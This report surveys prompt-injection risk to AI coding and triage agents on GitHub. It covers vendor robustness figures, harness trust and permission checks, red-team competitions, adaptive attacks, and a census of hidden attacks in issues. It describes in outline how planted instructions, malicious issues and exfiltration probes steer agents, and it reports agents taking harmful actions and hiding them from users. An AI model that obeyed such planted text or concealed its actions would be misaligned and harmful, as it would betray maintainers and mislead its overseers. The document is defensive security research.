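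Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive" and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, because they usually don't know the details of their target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both reasons are weaker for a public repository, where an attacker can usually read the workflow file and practise on a private copy. Few attackers could train a tool like Shade, though, and an attack on an unfamiliar project would lack the advantage of training on the test itself.

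The probes cut the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Screening this effective slows an attack and causes more failed attempts, so it helps most if somebody is watching for them.

### Text that arrives in the user's message

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) states that resistance improved for web pages and tools but got worse for text that users paste in themselves. Pasted text is a hard case because the model has learned, under the instruction hierarchy, to give the user's messages more weight than tool results.

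An automated workflow can create the same situation without anyone pasting anything. If it copies a new issue into the agent's prompt, the stranger's words may arrive as part of the user's message. Training on hostile tool results may then help less, and probes that inspect only tool results wouldn't examine the issue. Maintainers can avoid this by having the agent fetch the issue through a tool, which at least labels the text as coming from outside.

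Many triage agents run on cheap models, which don't necessarily benefit from progress in the most capable ones. Anthropic designed Haiku 5.5 for quick, repetitive work like triage, and *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that its resistance to injected instructions has also improved markedly.

### Figures for GPT-6 and Gemini 4

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect injections and 99.99 per cent of direct ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Direct injections come from the person using the application, so the indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads issues. It implies that about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. That failure rate looks close to the 3.1 per cent that Gray Swan measured for a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, but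 the tests are different. These percentages also can't be ranked against Anthropic's without the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards.

Google appears to have published no comparable figure for its Gemini 4 models. The nearest result on the September Gray Swan set is for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from outside Anthropic, at 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts. In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor describes its own benchmark as the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, that model has resisted every other published test, but PromptArmor is also advertising its benchmark by making the claim.

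## The case for controlling whose text an agent obeys

Training teaches a model how much weight to give each role, but the harness assigns each passage its role. If the harness loads a stranger's file as the project's own guidance, a model that follows the file is behaving as its developers intended. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refusing an instruction in a pull request, which depends on the model, from loading an instruction file as authoritative, which "is harness behavior". Once the harness has loaded such a file, the model can't tell it from one the owner wrote. In the paper's tests, several models refused planted text in a pull request's description but obeyed it in an instruction file.

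On this view, many injections succeed because the harness either presents a stranger's text as the owner's or lets a stranger start a run with the project's permissions. Ordinary software can prevent both failures without judging what the text means, because GitHub records which account posted an item and which branch a file came from. RyotaK's first finding, the permission check that accepted any GitHub App, was a failure of this kind.

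### Who can start a run

Claude Code Action runs Claude Code in GitHub workflows. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to it, compared with 2,200 for OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 for Google's. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the action makes two checks before the agent starts. For issues and pull requests, the account that triggered the run must have write access to the repository. For every event, the account must belong to a person, unless the maintainers have listed the bot by name. On public projects, GitHub also withholds secrets from ordinary runs triggered by a pull request from a fork.

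Maintainers can relax both checks. Anthropic's *Security* document for the component labels the setting that admits users without write access "RISKY" and recommends it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. It also warns that the component doesn't check a listed bot's permissions, so a project that lists all bots may let anyone who creates a GitHub App start the agent. Yet the official triage example that Isbarov and colleagues tested admitted every user.

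A project can also limit who triggers the agent by writing a condition into the workflow file. In a workflow from OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, the agent reviews a pull request only when an owner, member or collaborator asks for it in a comment. This is less precise than checking for write access, because some collaborators can manage labels but can't change code.

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,265 agent workflows in GitHub projects. Among those that an issue or comment could start, 85 per cent restricted who could start them, but only 19 per cent declared what the access token could do. Maintainers seem to adopt author checks more readily than least privilege. Author checks were less common with a trigger that gives a run the project's secrets even when the pull request comes from a fork. Only 55 per cent of the 327 workflows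 that used it restricted who could start them. These figures cover conditions declared in workflow files, so they may miss checks built into components like Anthropic's.

### Whose text the run receives

A trigger check establishes who asked for a run, but not who wrote the text the agent will read. Suppose the calendar library's maintainers start their agent by hand instead of letting new issues trigger it. When a maintainer asks it to look into the leap-day crash, the request passes the check, and the agent then reads the stranger's issue.

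Instruction files are the easier part of this problem. A workflow that reviews a pull request often copies the proposed version of the project into the agent's working folder, where the harness finds the contributor's instruction file instead of the project's. Anthropic advises maintainers to put the approved branch in the main folder and copy the proposed files into a subfolder if the agent needs them. Claude Code Action now also restores the agent's settings and its list of MCP servers from the approved branch before the agent starts, according to *CVE-2026-47751* in OSV, a public database of software flaws. Projects that use Anthropic's lower-level component get neither this restoration nor the trigger checks.

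Any such list of protected files goes out of date. During their study, Isbarov and colleagues saw the files that can configure an agent expand from Markdown instructions to include custom commands and custom tools. The vendor decides which files can do this, so a maintainer's filter may be incomplete within months.

Maintainers can list the accounts whose comments the agent may receive from discussion threads. The component also strips HTML comments, invisible characters and other hidden text. Anthropic expects people to find new ways of hiding text and recommends that maintainers review the raw source of all text from outside contributors before the agent processes it.

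The component also filters out text added after a maintainer authorises a run, so that nobody can change what the agent reads. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw in this filter. A collaborator without write access couldn't start the agent, but could wait for a maintainer to start it and then get new text into the authorised run. According to CodeAnt AI, this was possible because the component tied its permission check to one event and its time limit to another. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10.

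### Trusting a folder

On a developer's own machine, no outside account triggers the agent, so the harness prompts the developer to confirm that they trust the folder. Claude Code shows this dialog the first time someone starts an interactive session in a folder. The choice matters because a repository's settings can name MCP servers for the harness to start. These servers are ordinary programs that run with the developer's privileges, and they can do harm without involving the model.

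*TrustFall*, published in May 2026 by the security company Adversa AI, compared the dialogs of four command-line agents. All four made acceptance the default answer and started the repository's servers once the developer accepted. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name. Cursor's agent warned about them without listing them, while Claude Code and Copilot CLI asked a general question that didn't mention them. An earlier Claude Code dialog included a warning and let the developer trust the folder with the servers switched off. Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for a project's servers, which some kinds of session skip.

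### Which reports vendors fix

Anthropic's decisions about Claude Code on developers' machines mostly depend on whether the harm comes before or after consent. Anthropic fixed a flaw, recorded as *CVE-2026-40068* in the US National Vulnerability Database, that let a malicious repository pass for a folder the developer had already trusted and so skip the consent dialog. Adversa AI lists three more fixes between October 2025 and March 2026, for repository settings that started programs before the dialog appeared, redirected the agent's traffic or suppressed the dialog.

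Anthropic declined the TrustFall report because the programs started after the developer had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic considers that agreement to be consent to the project's whole configuration.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a maintainer who trusts their own project, switches months later to a contributor's branch to review it, and opens Claude Code. The branch's configuration then runs a program before the maintainer has typed anything. Anthropic replied to the report that this was "working as designed". Trust in a folder covers whatever the developer later brings into it, including other branches, and Microsoft's VS Code editor follows the same model.

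This position has some merit, because developers who build or test a contributor's branch also run the contributor's code, so a stricter dialog would close only one of several routes of attack. Immersive Labs answers that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch anyone proposes for it. It suggests that the harness record the state of the configuration files when the developer grants trust, and ask again if they change. It concedes that some users would click through the extra prompts.

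Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's right to draw the boundary but disputes that users give informed consent, because the dialog doesn't mention the programs that will start if they agree. This objection is harder to answer, because consent can shift responsibility to a developer only if the developer knows what they are agreeing to.

Nobody sees a dialog in automated workflows, and Anthropic has treated a very similar problem there as a flaw. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) gives the history. In February, the security company reported that a pull request could bring its own MCP configuration into a run that a privileged user had started. The next day, a bot on the reporting platform classed it as a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report the same day. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity as low, later raised it to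 medium, and confirmed a fix on 24 March.

Microsoft (2026) reported another flaw on 29 April. Claude Code's sandbox kept credentials away from shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could reach them. Microsoft's test used the setting that Anthropic calls risky, but the gap is hard to blame on the maintainers because the protection that failed is one Anthropic switches on for exactly this setting. Anthropic fixed the product within a week rather than blaming the configuration.

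People usually blame the project when an agent has too much permission. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* classifies RyotaK's later finding, that some workflows let anyone trigger the agent, as a misconfiguration. In July, the security company Noma Labs showed that a stranger's issue could lead an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows to publish the contents of a private repository. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that the attacker could bypass with persuasive wording. The workflow could read other repositories and post publicly, although GitHub's guidance recommends least privilege.

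A vendor can't know which permissions a project needs, so maintainers have to bear some of this responsibility. That argument is weaker when maintainers copied the risky setting from the vendor's own example, as many did with Anthropic's triage workflow.

### What an author check can't establish

Author checks help most against the attacks that training handles worst, those that are cleverly worded or repeated many times. The result of a check depends on the account that triggered the agent, so an attacker who fails it can't get through by rewording the issue or trying again. A project whose agent serves only its own developers loses little by using one.

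A public project loses more. In Isbarov and colleagues' tests, an author filter stopped every attack, but only by refusing to serve outsiders. A stranger who reports a real crash in the calendar library would have to wait until somebody with write access had time to look at the report, and the maintainers adopted the agent to avoid that wait.

The account that posts a text may also not belong to its author. A maintainer might paste a customer's error message or a fix from a forum into an issue, and the filter would let it through as the maintainer's own. Someone who takes over a maintainer's account would pass the filter too. Many texts, such as error logs and a dependency's documentation, have no GitHub account attached for the filter to check.

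### Approving a run and approving an action

A project can accept outsiders' text without trusting it automatically by having a person decide case by case. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve an outside contributor's workflow run before it starts. Withholding approval stops an attack completely, but granting it neither restricts the agent nor cleans the text, as Isbarov and colleagues point out. The maintainer has to find any hostile instruction in the contribution before seeing what the agent will do with it.

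Approval of an action comes later, when the agent proposes a particular command. The person can then see the command, but not necessarily its effects. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the same routine command in two workspaces, but the project's files make it safe in one and harmful in the other. Automated approvers that read only the text blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Those that could observe a command's effects allowed less harm and raised fewer false alarms.

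When Claude Code runs in an unattended workflow, nobody is there to approve individual calls. By default, it denies any call that needs approval unless someone has allowed it beforehand, according to Anthropic. A maintainer who approves such a run therefore approves all the previously allowed calls at once.

### How carefully people review prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people face so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe.

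An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

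Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with that classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and they might well have been more careful with real credentials on the machine. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and an attacker would try to make a command look routine.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

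*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, supports the same conclusion. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. This habit was more common among developers who had heard of agents causing security or privacy problems. The sample wasn't representative, and heavy users may hear about more incidents. Still, the survey gives little support to the idea that warning developers will make them read approval prompts.

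Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. Plans come up less often than commands, and a developer can compare a plan with what they asked for. A maintainer who has to approve only the closing of security reports would probably read each request more closely than a developer who has to approve fifty commands in an afternoon.

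## Can a model be relied on to ignore instructions in what it reads?

Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, and checking who wrote a text doesn't help when a project has to accept text from strangers. Much therefore depends on whether the model itself ignores planted instructions. Supporters of training and designers who plan for injection disagree about how reliably it will. In the most relevant tests, attackers try hard, and the results include their failures as well as their successes.

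### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models performed best. Participants could hardly have gone easy on them, because Gray Swan hid the models' identities behind random names that differed for each participant.

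In 18 of the competition's 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or shopping services. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, and the attacker had one place to write and one harmful action to make the agent take. The harmful action was always related to the task. For example, the attacker might have to get an agent that was fixing a bug to insert a backdoor. The coding scenarios used copies of real open-source projects, pull-request reviews and transcripts from real coding tools. Attackers could write in places such as code comments, configuration files and pull-request descriptions.

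In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model then judged whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. The success rate is the number of attacks that passed divided by all attempts. About three in four attempts count as failures because participants saw the agent's response and did not submit the attack for judging.

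The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.82 per cent of the time against tool-use agents, 3.13 per cent against computer-use agents and 2.51 per cent against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because the real transcripts resembled material from the models' safety training. Participants also chose which scenarios and models to attack, so differences in effort could explain some of the gap.

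No model resisted every attack. These rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the others and Opus 4.5, the best model, in 13. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of some 320 per scenario, and none worked in the remaining 24 scenarios, so persistence alone didn't achieve much of what an attacker might want. But successes against every model accumulated at a fairly steady pace, so participants weren't running out of ideas when the competition ended.

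The rates would be higher if an attack did not also have to be hidden to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Hiding matters when a developer reads the agent's reply and could undo the damage. It matters much less for a triage agent in an automated workflow, where the action takes effect before anyone reads the reply, so 16 per cent is the more relevant figure there.

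The results support the view that training makes a difference. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rates against each model with the models' scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions and found only a weak relationship (a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be chance). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Developers apparently can't count on a more capable model being more resistant, and have to train for resistance.

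### Attacks that carry over to other models

Gray Swan then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, including those the attacks had not originally targeted. Of the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, between 44 and 81 per cent worked on each of the other models. But attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model and one of the easiest to mislead, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on its sister model Sonnet 4.5 only 1 per cent of the time.

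An attacker who gets past the strongest model can therefore expect the same attack to work on many weaker ones, but practising on a free open model is poor preparation for attacking the strongest. Some attacks also needed little adaptation to a new task. One group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of weaknesses in how models in general learn to follow instructions. It also adds to the worry that one successful text could affect many projects, even if they use different vendors' agents. However, the range of 44 to 81 per cent is based on only 44 attacks, so its exact limits are unreliable.

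The reruns also showed that a single trial is unreliable. Many attacks failed when Gray Swan repeated them on a model they had previously worked on. The competition ran each attack only once per model, so some attacks that failed would have succeeded if run again.

Real attackers would usually know less than the participants, who saw the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Even on a public project, an attacker can't see a developer's private session. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. They didn't test attackers who could follow up after seeing the agent's first response.

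Ten of the 13 models ran without reasoning, meaning that they answered without first working through the problem in writing. Reasoning may help, since attacks on Kimi K2 in the reruns worked 30 per cent of the time with it and 35 per cent without. But it does not guarantee resistance, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had reasoning switched on and still did worst.

The models are also about a year old. Gray Swan added Gemini 3 Pro for the reruns, and 16 per cent of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that improvement is probably real, but no participant had the chance to write attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, and the set included many written for its predecessor.

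### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined how much testing against a fixed set of attacks can overstate a defence's strength. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods that could adapt to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which depend on defences of this kind.

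Several of the defences that failed have had a large influence on how developers protect agents:

- Spotlighting let through as little as 1 per cent of a benchmark's standard attacks, but more than 95 per cent under adaptive attack.
- For a later version of the SecAlign training method, the figures were 2 and 96 per cent.
- The StruQ training method failed in every case the researchers tried.
- Adaptive attacks got past three of four separate detectors more than 90 per cent of the time, and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time.

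Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a set of scenarios that both the participants and an automated attacker tried, the automated attacker succeeded in 69 per cent, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer who tests a model only with automated attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that a determined person would find.

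These results show that the defences can be broken, but they don't measure how much effort a real attack would take. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power, and a search could fail many times before it succeeded. A 95 per cent success rate therefore doesn't mean that an attacker's first issue on a real project would have a 95 per cent chance of working. The researchers still see some value in detectors, which can stop unsophisticated attackers.

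The findings are also stronger evidence against older training methods than against current ones. The trained defences in the study learned from attacks that their designers had prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, where researchers have studied similar attacks for longer, training produced real robustness only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI's automated attacker for its browser agent works on much the same principle. Even in image recognition, the protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training.

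A test's result can depend on how many attempts it allows. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, uses 21 scenarios in which an automated attacker sees the agent's response and changes its approach in the next round. Attackers succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time in the first round, so a test that ended there would have made the models look almost perfectly safe.

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80 per cent success rate against Claude Code's auto mode. Willison (2026) added a correction in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the attack was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions.

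### Tests on repositories

The figure of up to 84 per cent for poisoned rule files comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues' *Your AI, My Shell* (2025). They wrote 314 malicious instructions, covering 70 techniques from a standard catalogue of attacks, and planted them in rule files for two AI code editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The attacks succeeded between 41.1 and 84.1 per cent of the time, depending on the editor, the model and the project.

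Several choices pushed these rates up. Liu and colleagues let the editors run every command without approval, and the standard request told the agent to follow the poisoned file. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out only part of it, though in a manually checked sample about 90 per cent of the successes were complete. The choice of a rule file probably mattered too, as it did in Isbarov and colleagues' tests of instruction files.

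A ranking of models can change with the harness around them. With Claude 4 Sonnet, attacks succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time in Cursor and 52.2 per cent in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 76.8 and 41.1 per cent. Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so a developer can't assume that a result from one product will hold in another.

Issues give outsiders a more direct route. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) examined what happens when a developer hands an agent a malicious issue, testing Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents took the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs, or 66.5 per cent. Almost all refusals came from the models rather than the software around them. Sonnet 4.6 selectively blocked actions with serious consequences, while the OpenAI models were broadly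 vulnerable.

The study is narrower than its number of runs suggests. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an entry in a catalogue of research on attacks, reports that all the malicious issues derive from six real ones in two Python projects. Singh and colleagues turned these into 696 variants, covering four kinds of unsafe action and six ways of delivering the text, such as an issue comment or an attached PDF. They ran each variant on six combinations of agent and model, always with the same request from the developer. The thousands of runs therefore give a precise figure for these variants but little evidence about the issues an ordinary project receives.

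It can also be unclear what the developer authorised. Some of the unsafe actions involved installing packages or changing a project's configuration, which fixing a real bug sometimes requires. If a developer asks an agent to resolve an issue and the issue calls for a new package, the agent can't refuse merely because the request came from the issue. It has to judge whether the package is legitimate, which is harder than recognising an instruction that has nothing to do with the bug.

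### What the user asks for

Developers choose an agent's task and how to phrase it, even though they can't control what an attacker writes. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied both the task and its phrasing in 1,920 runs across 20 real projects. Most of the experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4. The researchers planted harmful code in the projects, whereas the other tests used written instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the code and a file's contents reached their server.

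| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The task made the largest difference. When the user asked agents to run the tests, they tended to execute the test files without inspecting them. When the user asked them to install the project, they were more likely to inspect the build file and notice the planted code. The rates for the last two tasks were low because fixing a bug gave agents less reason to run the poisoned file. Greater suspicion doesn't explain these rates, since the agents almost never warned anyone.

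The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Across an ordinary request and three restyled versions, the attack success rate ranged from 20.5 to 26.5 per cent, and only the very terse version differed reliably from the ordinary one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that terse requests were safer because the agent explored the project more thoroughly and discovered the poisoned file, but they also suggest that it did less work and never ran the file. These explanations are incompatible, and their detailed example supports the second, because the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the poisoned tests. If that is the general reason, terse requests offer no real protection, and the agent also does less of what the developer wanted.

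Liu and colleagues had found a similar result in a smaller trial with Cursor, where changing the user's request left the number of successful attacks between 17 and 19 out of 20. Changing the attacker's framing of the planted text moved it from 0 to 19. The attacker's wording therefore matters far more than the user's, and a test with only one framing could make an agent look either safe or highly vulnerable.

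Security advice in the agent's instructions did little to stop attacks. Zhu and colleagues added rules such as a ban on running unverified code. Agents then warned the user in 14.8 per cent of runs, up from 10.5 per cent without them, but attacks succeeded about as often (22.3 per cent, compared with 22.6). The warning often came after the code had already run.

The harness again made a large difference. With the same model and no added instructions, attacks succeeded in 22.6 per cent of runs in Codex and 7.7 per cent in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OpenCode also finished fewer of its tasks. This may explain part of the gap, because an agent that runs less of a project's code is less likely to run malicious code hidden in it.

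### Why the rates can't be compared

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in three of these studies, and its results show how much a success rate depends on the test.

| Study | What the rate measures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | All attempts, if the agent took the harmful action and hid it | 8.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | All attempts, whether or not the agent hid the action | About 16% |
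| Liu and colleagues | Instructions in a rule file, in GitHub Copilot | 41.1% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Reruns of attacks that had already beaten some model | 45% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same rule-file instructions, in Cursor | 76.8% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Adaptive attacks, with Google's Model Armor detector added | Above 90% |

The six figures measure different things, which is how the model with an extra defence can have the highest rate. The first difference is which attacks are counted. The competition's rate includes every idea that failed, whereas the reruns started with attacks that had already succeeded somewhere. An adaptive attacker can discard many failures before finding an attack that counts.

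The definition of a successful attack also varies. It can mean that the agent started a command, completed a harmful action, or did so without the user finding out. *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents from the British government's AI Security Institute, scores resistance, detection and completion of the real task separately. Separate scores are more useful than a single rate because an agent that does nothing resists every attack. For the same reason, *RepoGuardBench*, a 2026 benchmark for small open models, measures both whether the agent repairs the code and whether it follows the planted text.

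The studies also differed in how much authority the planted text had and how freely the agent could act. A rule file carries more weight than an issue comment, and an agent that can run any command has more ways to fail than one that must ask permission first. The laboratories' own figures differ in other ways too, such as which safeguards were on and how long the attacker had trained.

Comparisons within one study are safer because most of these conditions stay the same. They support the conclusions that models differ a great deal, that the harness matters, and that adaptive attacks succeed much more often than fixed ones. Some findings also recur across studies. For example, Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model in both Singh and colleagues' and Zhu and colleagues' tests, although the rates in the two tests were very different. But none of the figures gives the chance that the next hostile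 issue on a particular project will succeed.

### What would show that refusal is enough

Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can never prove a defence robust. At best, it shows that the testers tried as hard as they could to break the defence and failed. Supporters of training need only evidence that the risk is small enough for what the agent can do.

The amount of testing needed depends on the risk a project will accept. If each injection attempt succeeds with a small probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. So if a model resists all n attempts, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n.

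Suppose a project expects 100 hostile attempts a year and will accept one success in a century. No more than 1 in 10,000 attempts can then succeed, and showing that the agent meets this limit takes a test in which about 30,000 independent attempts all fail. In Anthropic's test, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. If those requests were independent and typical of real attacks, the result would support a limit of about 1 in 900. That might be acceptable for an agent that only suggests labels, but probably not for one that publishes releases.

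A convincing test of whether a model ignores planted instructions would need skilled attackers as well as automated tools. The attackers would have to know how the defence works and have time to revise their attempts, since even 30,000 attempts would show very little if they all repeated one weak attack. They would need to attack the whole product as people use it, including any older model it sometimes falls back on, through every route that outsiders' text can take into it. The planted requests should include routine-looking ones, such as installing a package or closing a duplicate issue. The agent would also have to keep doing its ordinary work well, and someone other than the vendor should be able to repeat the result for each new model.

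If a product passed such a test, designers could reasonably rely mainly on refusal to stop planted instructions, at the level of risk the test covered. No published result comes close to meeting all these conditions. Even a product that passed could still be vulnerable to attacks like those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the agent ran harmful code because its user had asked it to run the tests. Refusing a stranger's instructions doesn't prevent such attacks, so a developer who lets an agent run outsiders' code would still need a sandbox.

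## How often are agents attacked through repositories, and with what result?

Laboratory tests measure what an agent does once hostile text has reached it, but they cannot show how often anyone sends such text, which also affects the risk to a project. The best evidence on frequency is the November 2026 census of GitHub by Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware. The census counts only some kinds of attempt and does not measure their results. Evidence about results comes from a few incidents that victims and investigators have described.

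### How the census worked

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million items. They used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, for comments and for the earlier months back to August 2025. This added about 47.6 million items, for a total of 142.7 million.

They first searched a month of this material for phrases typical of injections. Of the 123 candidates, 116 were false alarms, mostly coincidental wording or people discussing and testing for prompt injection. They therefore switched to a five-stage search for concealment.

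1. Software extracted the HTML comments and discarded the markers that common tools leave behind. About 4.9 million items still had hidden text.
2. A small, fast model, GPT-5.6 Luna, looked for text that might be addressed to an AI agent and flagged 34,448 items.
3. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, re-examined those with more context and kept 13,141.
4. A comparison with the projects' own templates removed 7,890.
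5. Reviewers read each of the remaining 5,251 items on GitHub, along with the repository and sometimes its code. They confirmed 2,281 as text aimed at AI agents, spread over 435 repositories.

Terra had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks. In the last stage, the reviewers confirmed only 32 of these and found another 11 attacks among the items Terra had labelled as something else. A count based on the models' labels alone would have been more than twenty times too high.

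The reviewers called a text an attack if it tried to make somebody else's agent act against that person's or project's interests. They excluded owners testing their own agents and harmless probes that openly identified themselves as tests. They counted probes that send data to an outside collection service, because such a service can receive real secrets. Six attacks were of this kind. Security researchers favour these probes, so some of the attackers may have been hunting for bug bounties. Few attackers used throwaway accounts. Among the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted.

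### Forty-three attacks

Most of the text that people hide for agents is benign.

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projects steering their own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request that Copilot write its review in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A line telling agents not to fill in the part of a form meant for a person |
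| Attacks | 43 | A forged note telling a triage agent that an issue has passed review |

The 43 attacks work out to about one per 3.3 million items. In 19 of them, the attacker wanted the agent's secrets, usually the credentials available to the workflow. Another 16 tried to get the agent to do an unrelated task. Eleven of those came from a single account, which filed the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories on one day in June. Any agent that took up the work was supposed to bookmark all the account's projects first. The remaining 8 attacks tried to manipulate an agent's decision, for instance by getting a triage agent to let an issue through or to change labels on somebody else's pull request.

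Attackers aimed 24 of the 43 attacks at a specific agent that the project ran: 17 at triage agents, 5 at agents with a command line in an automated workflow and 2 at review agents. The other 19 addressed any agent that happened to read the item. Of all 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories belonging to six large vendors: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and the search-software company Elastic. These companies used agents on public issues early and openly.

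The number of attacks shows no clear trend. Apart from the eleven bait issues, the complete four-month collection contains 4 attacks from June, 5 from July, 8 from August and 4 from September. Over the same months, the rate of all hidden text aimed at agents more than doubled.

On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact. One author had edited the text, and eight attacks were gone. Seven of those eight were bait issues that disappeared when the account deleted its own repositories. Microsoft's Wassette, the only attacked project to remove an attack, had removed the eighth. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read the attacks that remain online.

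Maintainers seem to attack visitors to their repositories even less often. Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of the two million most popular repositories and found four attacks, which were two texts that each appeared twice. They found none in 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories.

### Markers that anyone can copy

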